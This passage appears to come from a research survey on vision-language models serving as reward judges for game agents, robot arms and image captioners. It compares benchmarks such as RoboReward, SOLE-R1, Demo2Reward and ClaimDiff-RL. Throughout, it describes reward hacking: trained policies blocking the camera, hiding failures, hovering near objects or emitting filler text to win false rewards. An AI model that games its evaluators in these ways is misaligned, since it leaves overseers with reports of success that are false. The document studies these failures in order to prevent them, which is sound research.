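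More training could have shifted the results in either direction. The agents in the house might have found errors in CLIP that they had not yet exploited. The agents in the three games might have recovered, since they had only 1 million frames, or 8 million in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that takes about 1 billion to master. No experiment varied task length, reward form and training budget separately, so their relative importance is unknown. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a similar disagreement among researchers who train language models, over whether training amplifies false positives or is merely slowed by them.

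### Judges that answer in text

Newer systems mostly replace the similarity score with a model that answers a question about images. *VLM-AR3L* compares the two approaches by showing models 100 pairs of images per task and asking which image is closer to the goal. In four Minecraft tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly in about 76–82% of pairs, CLIP in about 50–64%, and MineCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on Minecraft videos, in 39–56%. For a robot arm opening a drawer, CLIP chose correctly in 7% of pairs, far worse than guessing, so its score must usually have been higher for the image farther from the goal.

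The researchers then trained Minecraft agents on these signals. One method uses Gemini's choices to train a network that scores single images. VLM-AR3L adds another network that compares the current image with an earlier one, and it gives a positive or negative reward only if the answer stays the same when the two images are swapped. The last column shows agents that received only a correct reward for success.

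| Task | CLIP similarity | Single-image scores | VLM-AR3L | Correct reward for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 59% | 53% | 85% | 84% |
| Milk a cow | 37% | 50% | 95% | 37% |
| Shear a sheep | 40% | 47% | 70% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 2% | 29% | 52% | 15% |

These success rates come from the best point in each of only three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. Still, one conclusion from 2024 no longer holds, because a vision-language reward can now beat a correct but rare reward in a complex game. Gemini's more accurate judgements can't fully explain this, since single-image scores based on the same model did much worse. The comparisons also taught an agent to keep moving clockwise around a ring, which single-image scores failed to do.

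Later work also found that false positives do the most damage. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a text-generating model's verdicts, and the reward rose while true success stayed at zero. *VLAW* (2026) reports too many false positives from direct yes-or-no answers. Much like BiMI, it therefore accepts an attempt only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeds 0.8. Text judges also have loopholes that a similarity score lacks. Gupta and Joshi review a language-model experiment in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, text judges also struggled in MiniGrid.

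*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that practised in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in its earlier training. Gemini set the tasks and scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The researchers had adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions to make its scores agree with human preferences on a small set of videos. The scores also accounted for unnecessary actions, which a similarity score has no obvious way to penalise.

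The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. But Gemini awarded those scores too, so the agent may have learned partly to do what Gemini scores highly. The researchers also had people instruct the agent step by step through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player can build. It got much further than it had before practising and built a shelter within an hour. This result does not depend on Gemini's scores.

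## Robots rewarded by a model that watches the video

No game program records what a real robot arm has done, so a VLM that can score videos is especially useful for robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 22 models could do this. The researchers had trained two of the models themselves, and these are also called RoboReward.

### A score from 1 to 5

The grader receives the instruction and a video of the whole attempt, and gives one score based on the state of the scene at the end. The examples in this table are invented and use the instruction "Put the mug on the plate".

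| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The arm moves the kettle |
| 2 | A small change, far from enough | The arm nudges the mug towards the plate |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed | The mug stands beside the plate |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed | The mug is on the plate, but the gripper still holds it |
| 5 | Everything done | The mug stands on the plate by itself |

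Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment in Robomimic, a simulator of robot-arm tasks. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL to predict success or failure, a continuous progress score, or one of five levels of progress. Then they used each version's predictions to improve robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. Policies rewarded with either kind of progress score learned nearly as fast as those rewarded by the simulator itself, while policies rewarded with predicted success or failure did clearly worse. The team preferred five levels to a continuous score because people can label them more consistently.

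### Failures made from successful videos

A grader has to learn what failure looks like, but robot datasets contain few failures. Lee and colleagues took most of their videos from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. All the demonstrations they took from it were successes, so a grader trained only on these could always be right by answering 5.

They therefore made failures in two ways:

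- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot has made only partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned a new instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and a small Qwen model wrote them.
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.

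GPT-5 mini then checked each example against the scale, and the program discarded those that did not fit. A smaller source, RoboArena, supplied real failures. Its testers had run robot policies and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted those scores to the five levels. The training set had 45,072 examples.

Training on the artificial failures made the smaller of the two RoboReward models much more accurate on the full benchmark. Its average error was 1.450 points without them, 1.075 with changed instructions only, and 0.845 with shortened videos as well. But on RoboArena's attempts, the error was about 0.80 in all three cases. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general grader needs failures from many robots and scenes, which RoboArena can't provide because it uses a single type of robot. That is plausible, but part of the gain may come from learning to recognise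 artificial failures, since the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena were made in the same two ways as the training failures.

### Twenty-two graders and 2,831 attempts

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot, with instructions that do not appear in the training set. One person checked each example and rejected any with an unjustified score. The checking screen also showed GPT-5 mini's argument for the score, which may have influenced some decisions. The Universal Verifier's arguments similarly changed annotators' verdicts on computer-use agents.

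The measure is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|,

where r̂ᵢ is the model's score for attempt i and rᵢ the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
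| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with further training on robot videos, which lowered its error by about a quarter. Newer general models were not reliably better. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse overall than GPT-5, although GPT-5.2 did slightly better on RoboArena. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 may do better.

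The models rank differently in the two columns. The overall figure averages 23 groups of videos with equal weight, so RoboArena counts for 1/23 of it although it supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 videos. On RoboArena, where the failures are real and people gave the scores, the unmodified Qwen3-VL 8B beat every OpenAI and Google model. GPT-5 mini's second place overall may be partly due to its role in making and filtering the other groups' labels.

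Results also varied widely between groups. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all on one set of picking and stacking tasks (0.395) but was off by 1.491 points on average when robots had to push or turn objects without gripping them. Even RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel. So a developer with a new robot and a new task can't tell from the overall figure how accurate the grader will be.

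Like accuracy, the error measure equally penalizes scores that are too high or too low, so giving a complete failure a 5 counts the same as giving a complete success a 1.

### Does a more accurate grader train a better robot?

Lee and colleagues tested this in the simulator. They took several versions of one grader, saved at different stages of training, along with the untrained base model. They measured each version's error on attempts it had not been trained on, then used that version to train policies on three tasks. The graders' accuracy and the policies' final performance had a correlation of 0.83.

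They take this as evidence that a fixed test can predict how useful a grader will be. But all the graders they compared were versions of one model, tested on videos from the simulator where the policies later trained. As a model learns, it probably gets better at everything, including whatever protects it from exploitation. Two unrelated models with equal errors might differ greatly in how easily a policy can mislead them. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with mathematics judges, policies exploited a more accurate judge more often than a less accurate one.

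The researchers also trained a real robot arm on two tasks that RoboReward had not been trained on, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. Each policy started from the same base, trained for 6,000 steps (at least 85 attempts), and then made 20 test attempts.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
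| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model built for reasoning about robots, but training with its rewards added only one success in 20 attempts on the monkey task. RoboReward's advantage over it on that task is too large to be due to chance. The gap between RoboReward and the person is less certain, because it is only five attempts on one task and two on the other. The person also gave rewards of 1 or 0, while the models used the five-level scale, so the comparison reflects the difference in scales as well as how accurately each judged the video.

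Other researchers had much less success with RoboReward. Gumbsch and colleagues used it to train simulated arms in Meta-World, a collection of tabletop tasks, and the arms hardly ever succeeded. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) also reported near-zero success on most of its tasks, both with RoboReward and with the grader from *Large Reward Models*. Both teams were testing competitors of their own methods, but there are other reasons to expect poor results. RoboReward learned from videos of real robots, and Meta-World's images look different. The robots in *SOLE-R1* also began with random movements, which accomplish almost nothing that a grader scoring only the end of the video could reward.

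### What Gemini reported seeing

To find out why Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave wrong scores, Lee and colleagues picked three videos it had misjudged and asked it to describe each in detail.

In one video, the gripper misses the drawer's handle and drops to the right of it, and the drawer stays shut. Gemini gave this attempt a score of 5. Its description of the scene was accurate down to the label on a can of green beans, but it also included the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back, "dragging the wooden box with it". Neither event is visible in the video. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model described what usually happens when a robot reaches for a handle, which would be a language prior applied to actions.

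The invented grasp does not fully explain the score. Dragging the whole box across the table doesn't open its drawer, so an attempt that matched Gemini's description would still have failed. Gemini may have overlooked this difference when scoring. The researchers asked for the score and the description separately, so the two may instead have come from separate misreadings.

Another video ended with the arm still holding the toy monkey above the towel. Gemini scored this 5 as well. Its description ended with the arm lowering the toy onto the towel, which would have justified the score but was not in the video.

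The remaining video shows the opposite error. The arm did open the drawer, but Gemini scored the attempt 2, and its description stopped with the gripper in front of the handle, about to grasp it. The description contained nothing false but left out the ending. These three examples show that a model can name every object in a scene and still be wrong about the one event that matters, but because they were chosen, they can't show how common each error is.

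### A reward that rose without a single success

Errors like these disrupted the training of a simulated robot arm in a study by Gumbsch and colleagues. The arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, Qwen3-VL 8B assessed from video whether the task was complete. The model often answered yes too early, for example while the arm was still lifting the nut. The arm's reward rose during training, but it never completed the task in any of the five runs.

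The researchers' measurements suggest why the arm never succeeded. They cut three expert demonstrations into clips that ended at every possible moment, so that some clips ended before the nut was in place and some after. With the original instruction, Qwen accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips and only 0.6% of the finished ones. On these clips, the formula for expected reward gives

E[r] = 0.053 + (0.006 − 0.053) × s = 0.053 − 0.047s,

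where s is the success rate. The reward falls as success rises, so even a policy that exploited nothing in particular would learn to leave the task unfinished. A false positive rate of 5.3% looks harmless until one compares it with the rate for real successes.

Gumbsch and colleagues designed this example to make the problem easy to see. Asking for a verdict at every step allows a policy to collect the same false reward repeatedly. In their main experiments, they asked for a verdict only at the end of each attempt, and some policies learned something even from the unimproved verdicts.

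### Learning from random behaviour

Schroeder and colleagues set a harder test. Their robots began with random movements and learned only from a VLM's estimate of progress, without demonstrations, a true reward or any signal of success. The 40 tasks included lifting cubes, opening microwaves and pressing buttons in four simulators, as well as a few tasks on a real robot arm.

SOLE-R1, the grader trained for this, is another version of Qwen3-VL 8B. At each step it receives the instruction, the opening frame, the most recent frames and its previous progress estimate. It writes a short account of what has changed and then gives a progress score between −100 and 100, which becomes the reward.

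Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks with SOLE-R1's rewards, on 7 with GPT-5's, and on 5 with Gemini's. An attempt counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it dropped the object afterwards.

The researchers also compared each grader's highest estimate of progress with what the robot had achieved. When GPT-5 or Gemini was the grader, most failures combined high estimates with little or no success, which is reward hacking. Across tasks, these graders mistook an object hidden from view for one lifted off the table, and a gripper near an object for one holding it. In real training runs, the policies learned to arrange the scene so that the grader confidently reported success, as the drawer robot did in the hypothetical example by blocking the camera.

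SOLE-R1's failures were mostly of another kind, in which the robot achieved little and the grader's estimate stayed low. The researchers went through 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main cause of the failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| It relied on a scene that resembled success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
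| It missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| It could not tell the state of a partly hidden object | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The 100 attempts were split among all the graders, so each percentage rests on a small number of cases. The difference in hallucinated success is still large, and it agrees with the comparison of estimated and true progress. SOLE-R1's errors were mostly failures to give rewards that it should have given. If a grader never rewards a robot for touching the button, the robot can't learn to touch it, but it also doesn't learn to hide the button.

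All these comparisons come from SOLE-R1's own developers, and the graders worked under different conditions. SOLE-R1 received views from outside and from the robot's wrist, while GPT-5 and Gemini received only the outside view and only the latest two moments. The developers chose this setup because, of several they tried on ten simple tasks, it gave the two models their best results. With combined views, the models sometimes reported several robots in the scene. On the real arm, SOLE-R1 scored all 20 frames of an attempt, while the other two scored 10. Only Gemini's prompt asked for a conservative estimate when in doubt, and its estimates were still inflated. A team that set out to get the best from GPT-5 might narrow the gap, but probably could not raise GPT-5's result from 7 tasks to 24.

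SOLE-R1 also had limits. In one long task in a cluttered scene, its rewards raised the success rate of an already trained policy from 2% to a median of 12%. That is still progress, since no policy succeeded there when the only reward was for completing the task.

### Training a grader on failure

Schroeder and colleagues attribute much of SOLE-R1's resistance to exploitation to the failures in its training data. In a simulator they took expert runs and inserted random movements at different points, so that the robot might miss the object, or grasp it and then drop it. The simulator knows where everything is, so a program could compute the true progress at each moment. It used a weighted distance,

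y = (1 − β) × (gripper to object) + β × (object to goal),

and rescaled it so that progress rises as y falls. Suppose β is 0.5, the gripper starts 40 cm from a can, and the can starts 60 cm from its goal. Then y starts at 50. When the gripper reaches the can, y is 30 and progress is 40%. When the can reaches the goal, y is 0 and progress is 100%.

A grader can learn from such labels that getting close to the can earns partial credit. The labels may be part of the reason SOLE-R1's estimate usually stopped at a moderate level when it mistook closeness for achievement.

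Real videos lack such measurements, so the researchers labelled their frames by time, as in *Large Reward Models*. They created setbacks by playing parts of a video backwards, so that a cup placed on a saucer, for example, rises off it.

Training on real mistakes made the rewards harder to exploit. A version of the model trained without the runs that contained random movements still had the reversed videos, but its rewards were much easier to exploit. Policies exploited them by hovering near an object, lining up with it, or hiding the failure from the camera. A reversed success never shows a gripper closing on air beside a handle, because the expert never did that. Leaving out general training on spatial relations and on differences between images also led to more reward hacking.

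RoboReward's examples of failure resemble the reversed videos more than the random movements. Outside RoboArena, they are all successful runs paired with a different instruction or cut short. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, RoboReward could misjudge behaviour that no expert would show, even though it scores well on a benchmark built from expert runs.

### What reasoning over frames adds

SOLE-R1 writes its reasoning before each score. When the researchers trained a version to give only the score, its robots learned less, mainly because the rewards became flatter and noisier rather than because of reward hacking. The rewards barely changed at small, decisive moments, such as when fingers closed on an object. So the reasoning mostly seems to help the model detect real progress, while training on failures helps it reject false progress.

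The grader's written reasoning is not evidence that the grader used the video. For real videos, another VLM wrote the reasoning in the training examples after being given the progress score it had to justify. This keeps the reasoning from describing success when the score falls, but its details could still be invented.

Reasoning is also slow. SOLE-R1 took about a second per frame on its own graphics processor, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro took eight or nine seconds through their public services. Some real-robot experiments with the larger models lasted up to five hours, compared with two for SOLE-R1.

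Gumbsch and colleagues, by contrast, gave Qwen3-VL, with no further training, only five frames and had it answer with a single character, 1 or 0. In their tests, these simplifications improved the results and made grading about ten times faster. The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when the model has been trained to reason about robot videos and has to judge every step instead of one finished attempt.

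### Rewriting the instruction

Training a new grader takes tens of thousands of videos. Demo2Reward, the method that Gumbsch and colleagues propose, changes only the words of the question and needs between 3 and 10 demonstrations:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that end at every possible moment, and label each clip as finished or unfinished.
2. Ask the grader about all the clips and count its errors.
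3. Give a second VLM the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the error rates and five misjudged clips, and have it write a better instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher, and repeat 100 times.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the grader rejects plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point therefore lowers the score as much as rejecting every finished clip instead of accepting them all.

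This scoring lets an instruction do well by making the grader reject everything. For a task in which the robot moves a can, such an instruction would score 1.000, while the original scored 0.749 (0.739 + 0.010) and the best one the researchers found scored 1.007. The search rarely leaves an instruction that makes the grader reject everything once it reaches one, so the researchers ran the search ten times for each task and kept the best result.

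| Task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Move a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Nut onto peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Square nut onto peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The grader is the same model before and after, so the instruction's wording alone moved these rates by up to 41 points. With the new wording, the grader rejected many more real successes on the can and square nut tasks. On the other two tasks it accepted some more, because it had accepted almost none before.

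The zeros are probably too optimistic, partly because the researchers measured them on the same demonstrations they had used to choose the wording. Every demonstration also ends in success, so the unfinished clips show an expert halfway through the task, not a beginner doing something wrong. The same gap in SOLE-R1's training data, a lack of real mistakes, made it exploitable.

Policies nevertheless learned more from the new instructions. Even on the square nut task, where the grader now missed 14 of every 15 finished clips and the difference between its two acceptance rates had shrunk from 32 points to 7, the policy did better than with the original wording. In Meta-World, success rates rose by up to 40 points, and on one task the policy came close to what it learned from the true reward. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the new wording raised success by about 20 points after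 100 attempts and matched a hand-written rule based on the arm's position. All these policies also had demonstrations to learn from, so they could improve with a grader that rarely accepted a clip, but a robot starting from random movements might never have received a reward.

Some of the winning instructions describe things that are not there. One mentions a red stick, although the stick is blue. Two instructions for closing a box require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which the task does not involve. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording fits how the model represents the picture. This wording worked about as well as the more sensible version, but nobody can check the reward by reading the instruction. It may also fail if the camera or lighting changes after the demonstrations, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

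### Asking for more confidence

A simpler fix is to keep the same question but require more confidence before accepting a yes. *VLAW* describes a small Qwen3-VL model that was fine-tuned on a robot's own attempts and tested on 40 hand-labelled attempts. When the model answered yes or no directly, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted had failed. The paper reports that requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced the false positives.

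Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of attempts accepted, so it may also discard real successes. ZeroGUI's requirement of unanimous votes on computer-use agents had the same drawback. The loss is tolerable in *VLAW* because there are plenty of attempts to choose from, most of them simulated. A sample of 40 is also too small to set a threshold precisely, and a model can be confidently wrong. If the grader is 95% sure that the robot has lifted a hidden object when it hasn't, a threshold of 0.8 will still accept the attempt.

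### Videos of things that never happened

Most of the attempts in *VLAW* come from a world model, a video generator that takes a camera image and a series of robot movements and predicts what the cameras would record. The policy acts inside these predictions, the grader picks out the successes, and the policy learns to imitate them. The world model produces 500 attempts per type of task in each round, compared with 50 on the real robot.

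The video generator can make errors that no grader can detect. If a real scoop would have missed the peanuts but the video shows it full, a grader that reports a full scoop is grounded in the video. But the video is wrong, so the policy still learns a movement that fails.

To measure this, the researchers replayed 50 recorded interactions in the generator, using the same movements, and compared the outcomes.

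| World model's training | Real failures shown as successes | Real successes shown as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| Demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

A generator adapted only with expert runs showed more than half the failures as successes. Adding the robot's own attempts, including its failures, to the training data almost eliminated this error, but the generator missed two more successes. As with the graders, when a model has learned mostly from successful robots, its output tends to show success, whether that output is a score, a description or a video.

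With the corrected generator, the policy's average success rate across five types of task rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds. A policy that imitated only its successful real attempts reached 75.2%. The tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard and drawing a circle, involve contact and soft materials that ordinary simulators handle badly. *VLAW* does not report results for a policy trained with the over-optimistic generator, so it is unclear how much the 11 false successes would have harmed training. The real attempts in each round would have limited the harm, because people recorded whether they succeeded.

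## Captions graded by a vision-language judge

A grader of long captions has to check dozens of claims and detect omissions, whereas a robot's grader usually judges one outcome. Several teams now grade captions with a VLM judge that receives the image, rather than with CIDEr, which compares captions only with human-written ones. They have found that a captioner can get high scores from such a judge by adding false details or by saying very little.

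### Saying only what is true, and saying enough

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, define the two qualities that a caption needs:

completeness = true claims in the caption / facts in the image

correctness = true claims in the caption / all claims in the caption

If an image contains ten facts, a caption with three true claims and no false ones scores 100% on correctness and 30% on completeness. A caption with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80% on both. Nobody can list every fact in a real photograph, so a reward can only estimate these quantities.

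Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B with a reward for completeness and a reward for correctness. To score completeness, a model tried to answer questions about the image from the caption alone. To score correctness, a VLM checked the caption's claims against the image. The table shows the results on images that contain text.

| Reward | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.2 | 82.3 |
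| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding only correctness raised correctness by about one point and lowered completeness by nearly ten. Rewarding both improved both scores, and on charts, rewarding either one alone also improved both. A captioner can therefore avoid the trade-off if it learns to read the image better.

A judge that gives one overall score has to strike this balance itself. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write captions using two small judges, which failed in opposite ways. One gave higher scores to short captions, probably because it was trained on the brief captions common in image-generation data. The captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". The other judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, gave higher scores to long captions, and the captioner learned to write long passages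 with little connection to the image.

Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with multiple-choice questions, which a text-only model answered from the caption. They kept a question only if a VLM answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This produced much more informative captions, but as in Vision-SR1, a false detail is not penalized if no question depends on it. When Tang and colleagues tracked training with a reward of this kind, correctness fell in the later stages while the reward kept rising.

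### One score or a list of differences

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes similar experiments with a much stronger judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. The researchers first trained the captioner, Qwen3-VL-32B, to imitate Gemini's captions of 2 million images. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 of these images, with eight captions for each, and compared several rewards.

In two of the runs, Gemini gave each caption an overall score from 0 to 10, with a reference caption in one run but not in the other. Gemini was instructed to score captions for accuracy and completeness, but to penalise false claims more than omissions.

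In other runs, the reward came from a list of differences:

1. Gemini receives the image, the new caption and a reference caption that it wrote earlier.
2. It lists the points on which the two captions differ, including details that only one of them mentions.
3. It checks each point against the image. Either caption may be right, or both, or neither.
4. It rates each caption's errors as minor (style), medium (an omission) or major (a false claim).
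5. A program turns these ratings into a reward.

Sun and colleagues gave their reward model human captions as facts. Here the reference only suggests what to check, and Gemini can overrule it.

The "actor-only" reward counts only the new caption's errors:

R = 1 − E / (1.6 × D),

where D is the number of differences and E is the sum of the error weights: 1 for a minor error, 1.25 for a medium one and 1.6 for a major one. Here is an invented example for the kitchen with the blue mug, the three apples and the jar labelled SALT:

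| Point | New caption | Reference | Weight of the new caption's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Four | Three | 1.6 |
| Jar's label | Not mentioned | SALT | 1.25 |
| Mug | Blue | Green | 0 |

E is 2.85 and D is 3, so the reward is 1 − 2.85/4.8, or 0.41. A "relative" version subtracts the reference's errors from the caption's, and gives 0.5 when the two captions are equally good. The reference's only error is the green mug, which counts for 1.6, so the relative reward is 0.5 − (2.85 − 1.6)/9.6, or 0.37.

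The weights determine when guessing is worthwhile. If the caption had left out the apples, its actor-only reward would have been 0.48. If it had given the right number, the captions would no longer have differed on that point, and the reward would have been 0.61. Guessing the number therefore raises the expected reward if the captioner has more than a 36% chance of being right. If all errors had the same weight, any chance of being right would be enough.

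The researchers found the same pattern when they varied the weights in the relative reward. With equal weights, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. The weights above gave 1.60 and 0.76, and a steeper set (1, 1.5 and 2) gave 1.32 and 0.92. Developers can therefore choose how to trade hallucinations against missing facts, which is much harder with a single overall score.

Under this formula, a new caption that differs from the reference only by one major error gets a reward of 0. If it also includes three true details that the reference lacks, the reward rises to 0.75, although the error remains. This encourages useful detail, but a captioner could also raise its reward by adding trivial true statements without correcting its errors.

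### Blocking the easy ways out

Gemini may find nothing to list in a caption with almost no content. If such captions earned the full reward, the captioner could learn to write them, so the program gives a neutral reward whenever D is zero.

Vague wording is another way to avoid errors. Gemini's instructions treat "red or orange" as an error if the image clearly shows the colour. A program also counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by

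e^(−0.1 × excess phrases).

A 180-word caption with five vague phrases is three over the limit, so it keeps 74% of its reward. With this penalty, vague phrases fell from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, while hallucinations and missing facts hardly changed. But the program counts phrases without using the image, so it also penalises justified uncertainty.

### What the captioners learned

The overall scores reduced hallucination quickly. They also made the captions much shorter and increased the number of missing facts, especially when Gemini had no reference. The lost detail lowered the scores on Capability, a public captioning benchmark:

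| Training | Object counts | Spatial relations | Text in the image | Average of nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.1 | 57.9 | 95.4 | 69.5 |
| Overall score, with reference | 37.0 | 57.2 | 93.8 | 67.9 |
| Overall score, no reference | 31.1 | 55.6 | 91.5 | 65.8 |
| Differences, actor-only | 45.6 | 59.0 | 93.0 | 69.3 |
| Differences, relative | 49.8 | 64.2 | 95.4 | 71.5 |

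The overall scores hurt object counts most, probably because a number is a risky claim that a captioner can easily leave out. The relative reward kept the captions longest and raised the score for counts above Gemini's 48.5. The actor-only reward made the captioner more cautious. It steadily reduced hallucination without a large increase in missing facts, but the average Capability score stayed about the same.

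Some of the benefit came from repairing earlier damage. Imitating Gemini's captions had lowered the model's average on five question-answering benchmarks from 66.9 to 58.2, and the relative reward raised it to 63.5. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and used the actor-only reward on the original Qwen model, the average rose to 67.5. They also stopped every run at step 200 because performance declined after that, even with the more detailed reward.

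### One model in several roles

For training, Gemini wrote the captions that the model imitated, wrote the references and gave the rewards. It then counted the errors on the researchers' test of 160 images. People wrote the references for this test, which makes omissions fairly easy to detect. If a reference mentions a clock and the caption does not, Gemini mostly has to compare two texts.

False claims are harder to check. When a caption mentions something that the human caption does not, Gemini alone judges whether the image supports it, and unclear cases do not count as hallucinations. The captioner may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, which neither the reward nor the test would detect.

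One experiment suggests how much Gemini overlooks. It diagnosed the captions from the relative-reward model twice, with and without the human captions:

| Errors found | With human captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per image | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Missing facts per image | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Captions with a hallucination | 111 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

Some of the additional errors may be false alarms. But the captions were identical, so Gemini probably missed many real errors when it had only the image to check them against. The captioner trained on overall scores without a reference learned from a judge with the same limitation. After training with the relative reward, 69% of captions still contained a hallucination (first column).

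Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% of them correct. This suggests that most of the errors Gemini reports are real, but because the experts started from its labels, they could not measure how many errors it missed.

The researchers also compared Gemini's error counts with those of GPT-5.2. For hallucinations, the correlation was 0.65 on captions from the imitation stage and about 0.46 on captions from the two models trained on differences. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the remaining errors being subtler. The drop could also mean that the captioners had learned to make errors that Gemini misses and GPT-5.2 catches. People could help settle this by checking the claims on which the two judges disagree.

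### Can a poor reference train a better captioner?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCap* that a judge cannot penalise errors it cannot perceive. They also warn against rewarding a captioner for matching a reference. If the reference mentions a dog that isn't in the image, the caption with the highest possible reward mentions it too.

Like ClaimDiff-RL, their method uses the reference to find points worth checking. A VLM looks for omissions and contradictions, checks them against the image and gives three scores from 0 to 10. The reward is

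0.05 × correctness + 0.04 × completeness + 0.01 × text quality,

so scores of 8, 6 and 10 give 0.74.

Lu and colleagues argue that with this reward a captioner can become better than its references. In their theory, an image contains N facts, the reference mentions m of them at random, and the judge catches an error only if it concerns one of those m facts. The probability that k errors all escape is a product of k factors:

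(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …

If a caption states 100 facts and gets three wrong, a reference that mentions 20 of those facts at random has a 51% chance of missing all three errors. The chance falls to 12% if it mentions 50. Errors are more likely to be penalised with a fuller reference, but the best caption has no errors in either case. By a similar formula, captions that include more true facts score higher. A poor reference should therefore slow training without changing its goal.

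The theory's weak point is its assumption that the reference is a random sample. A model that overlooks small objects will leave them out of every reference. In the first round, the references came from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model the researchers were about to train, so captions and references probably shared many omissions. The theory also treats the image as the final authority, but the judge has to interpret the image. A reference can draw the judge's attention to a detail without helping it interpret that detail correctly.

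The results were still strong. The table gives scores on CapMAS, a benchmark for detailed captions.

| Model or training | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 76.25 | 71.30 |
| Full reward, first round | 81.48 | 73.95 |
| Judge without the reference | 76.27 | 70.24 |
| Judge without the image | 81.37 | 73.77 |
| Full reward, second round | 86.42 | 74.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.99 | 73.92 |

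In the second round, Lu and colleagues started again from the original model and used references written by the captioner from the first round.

Taking the image away from the judge made almost no difference on this benchmark, but it lowered recall from 58.8% to 56.5% on another. Without the image, the judge could only reward agreement with a caption by the untrained model. Rewarding agreement may help in the same way as Yue and Vance's consistency reward, and it has the same limit when the model repeats an error every time.

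People also checked captions that VCap's second-round model and four larger models wrote for 500 images. A Qwen model proposed the errors for people to confirm, so any that it missed went uncounted. People confirmed 494 false statements by VCap, 442 by ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and 996 by GPT-5.4. VCap had the fewest confirmed omissions, but its captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 497 for Seed and 372 for GPT-5.4. Its error rate per word was therefore low, though many of its words describe mood and composition, which the annotators did not check. VCap's reward ranked pairs of captions in the same order as people did 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

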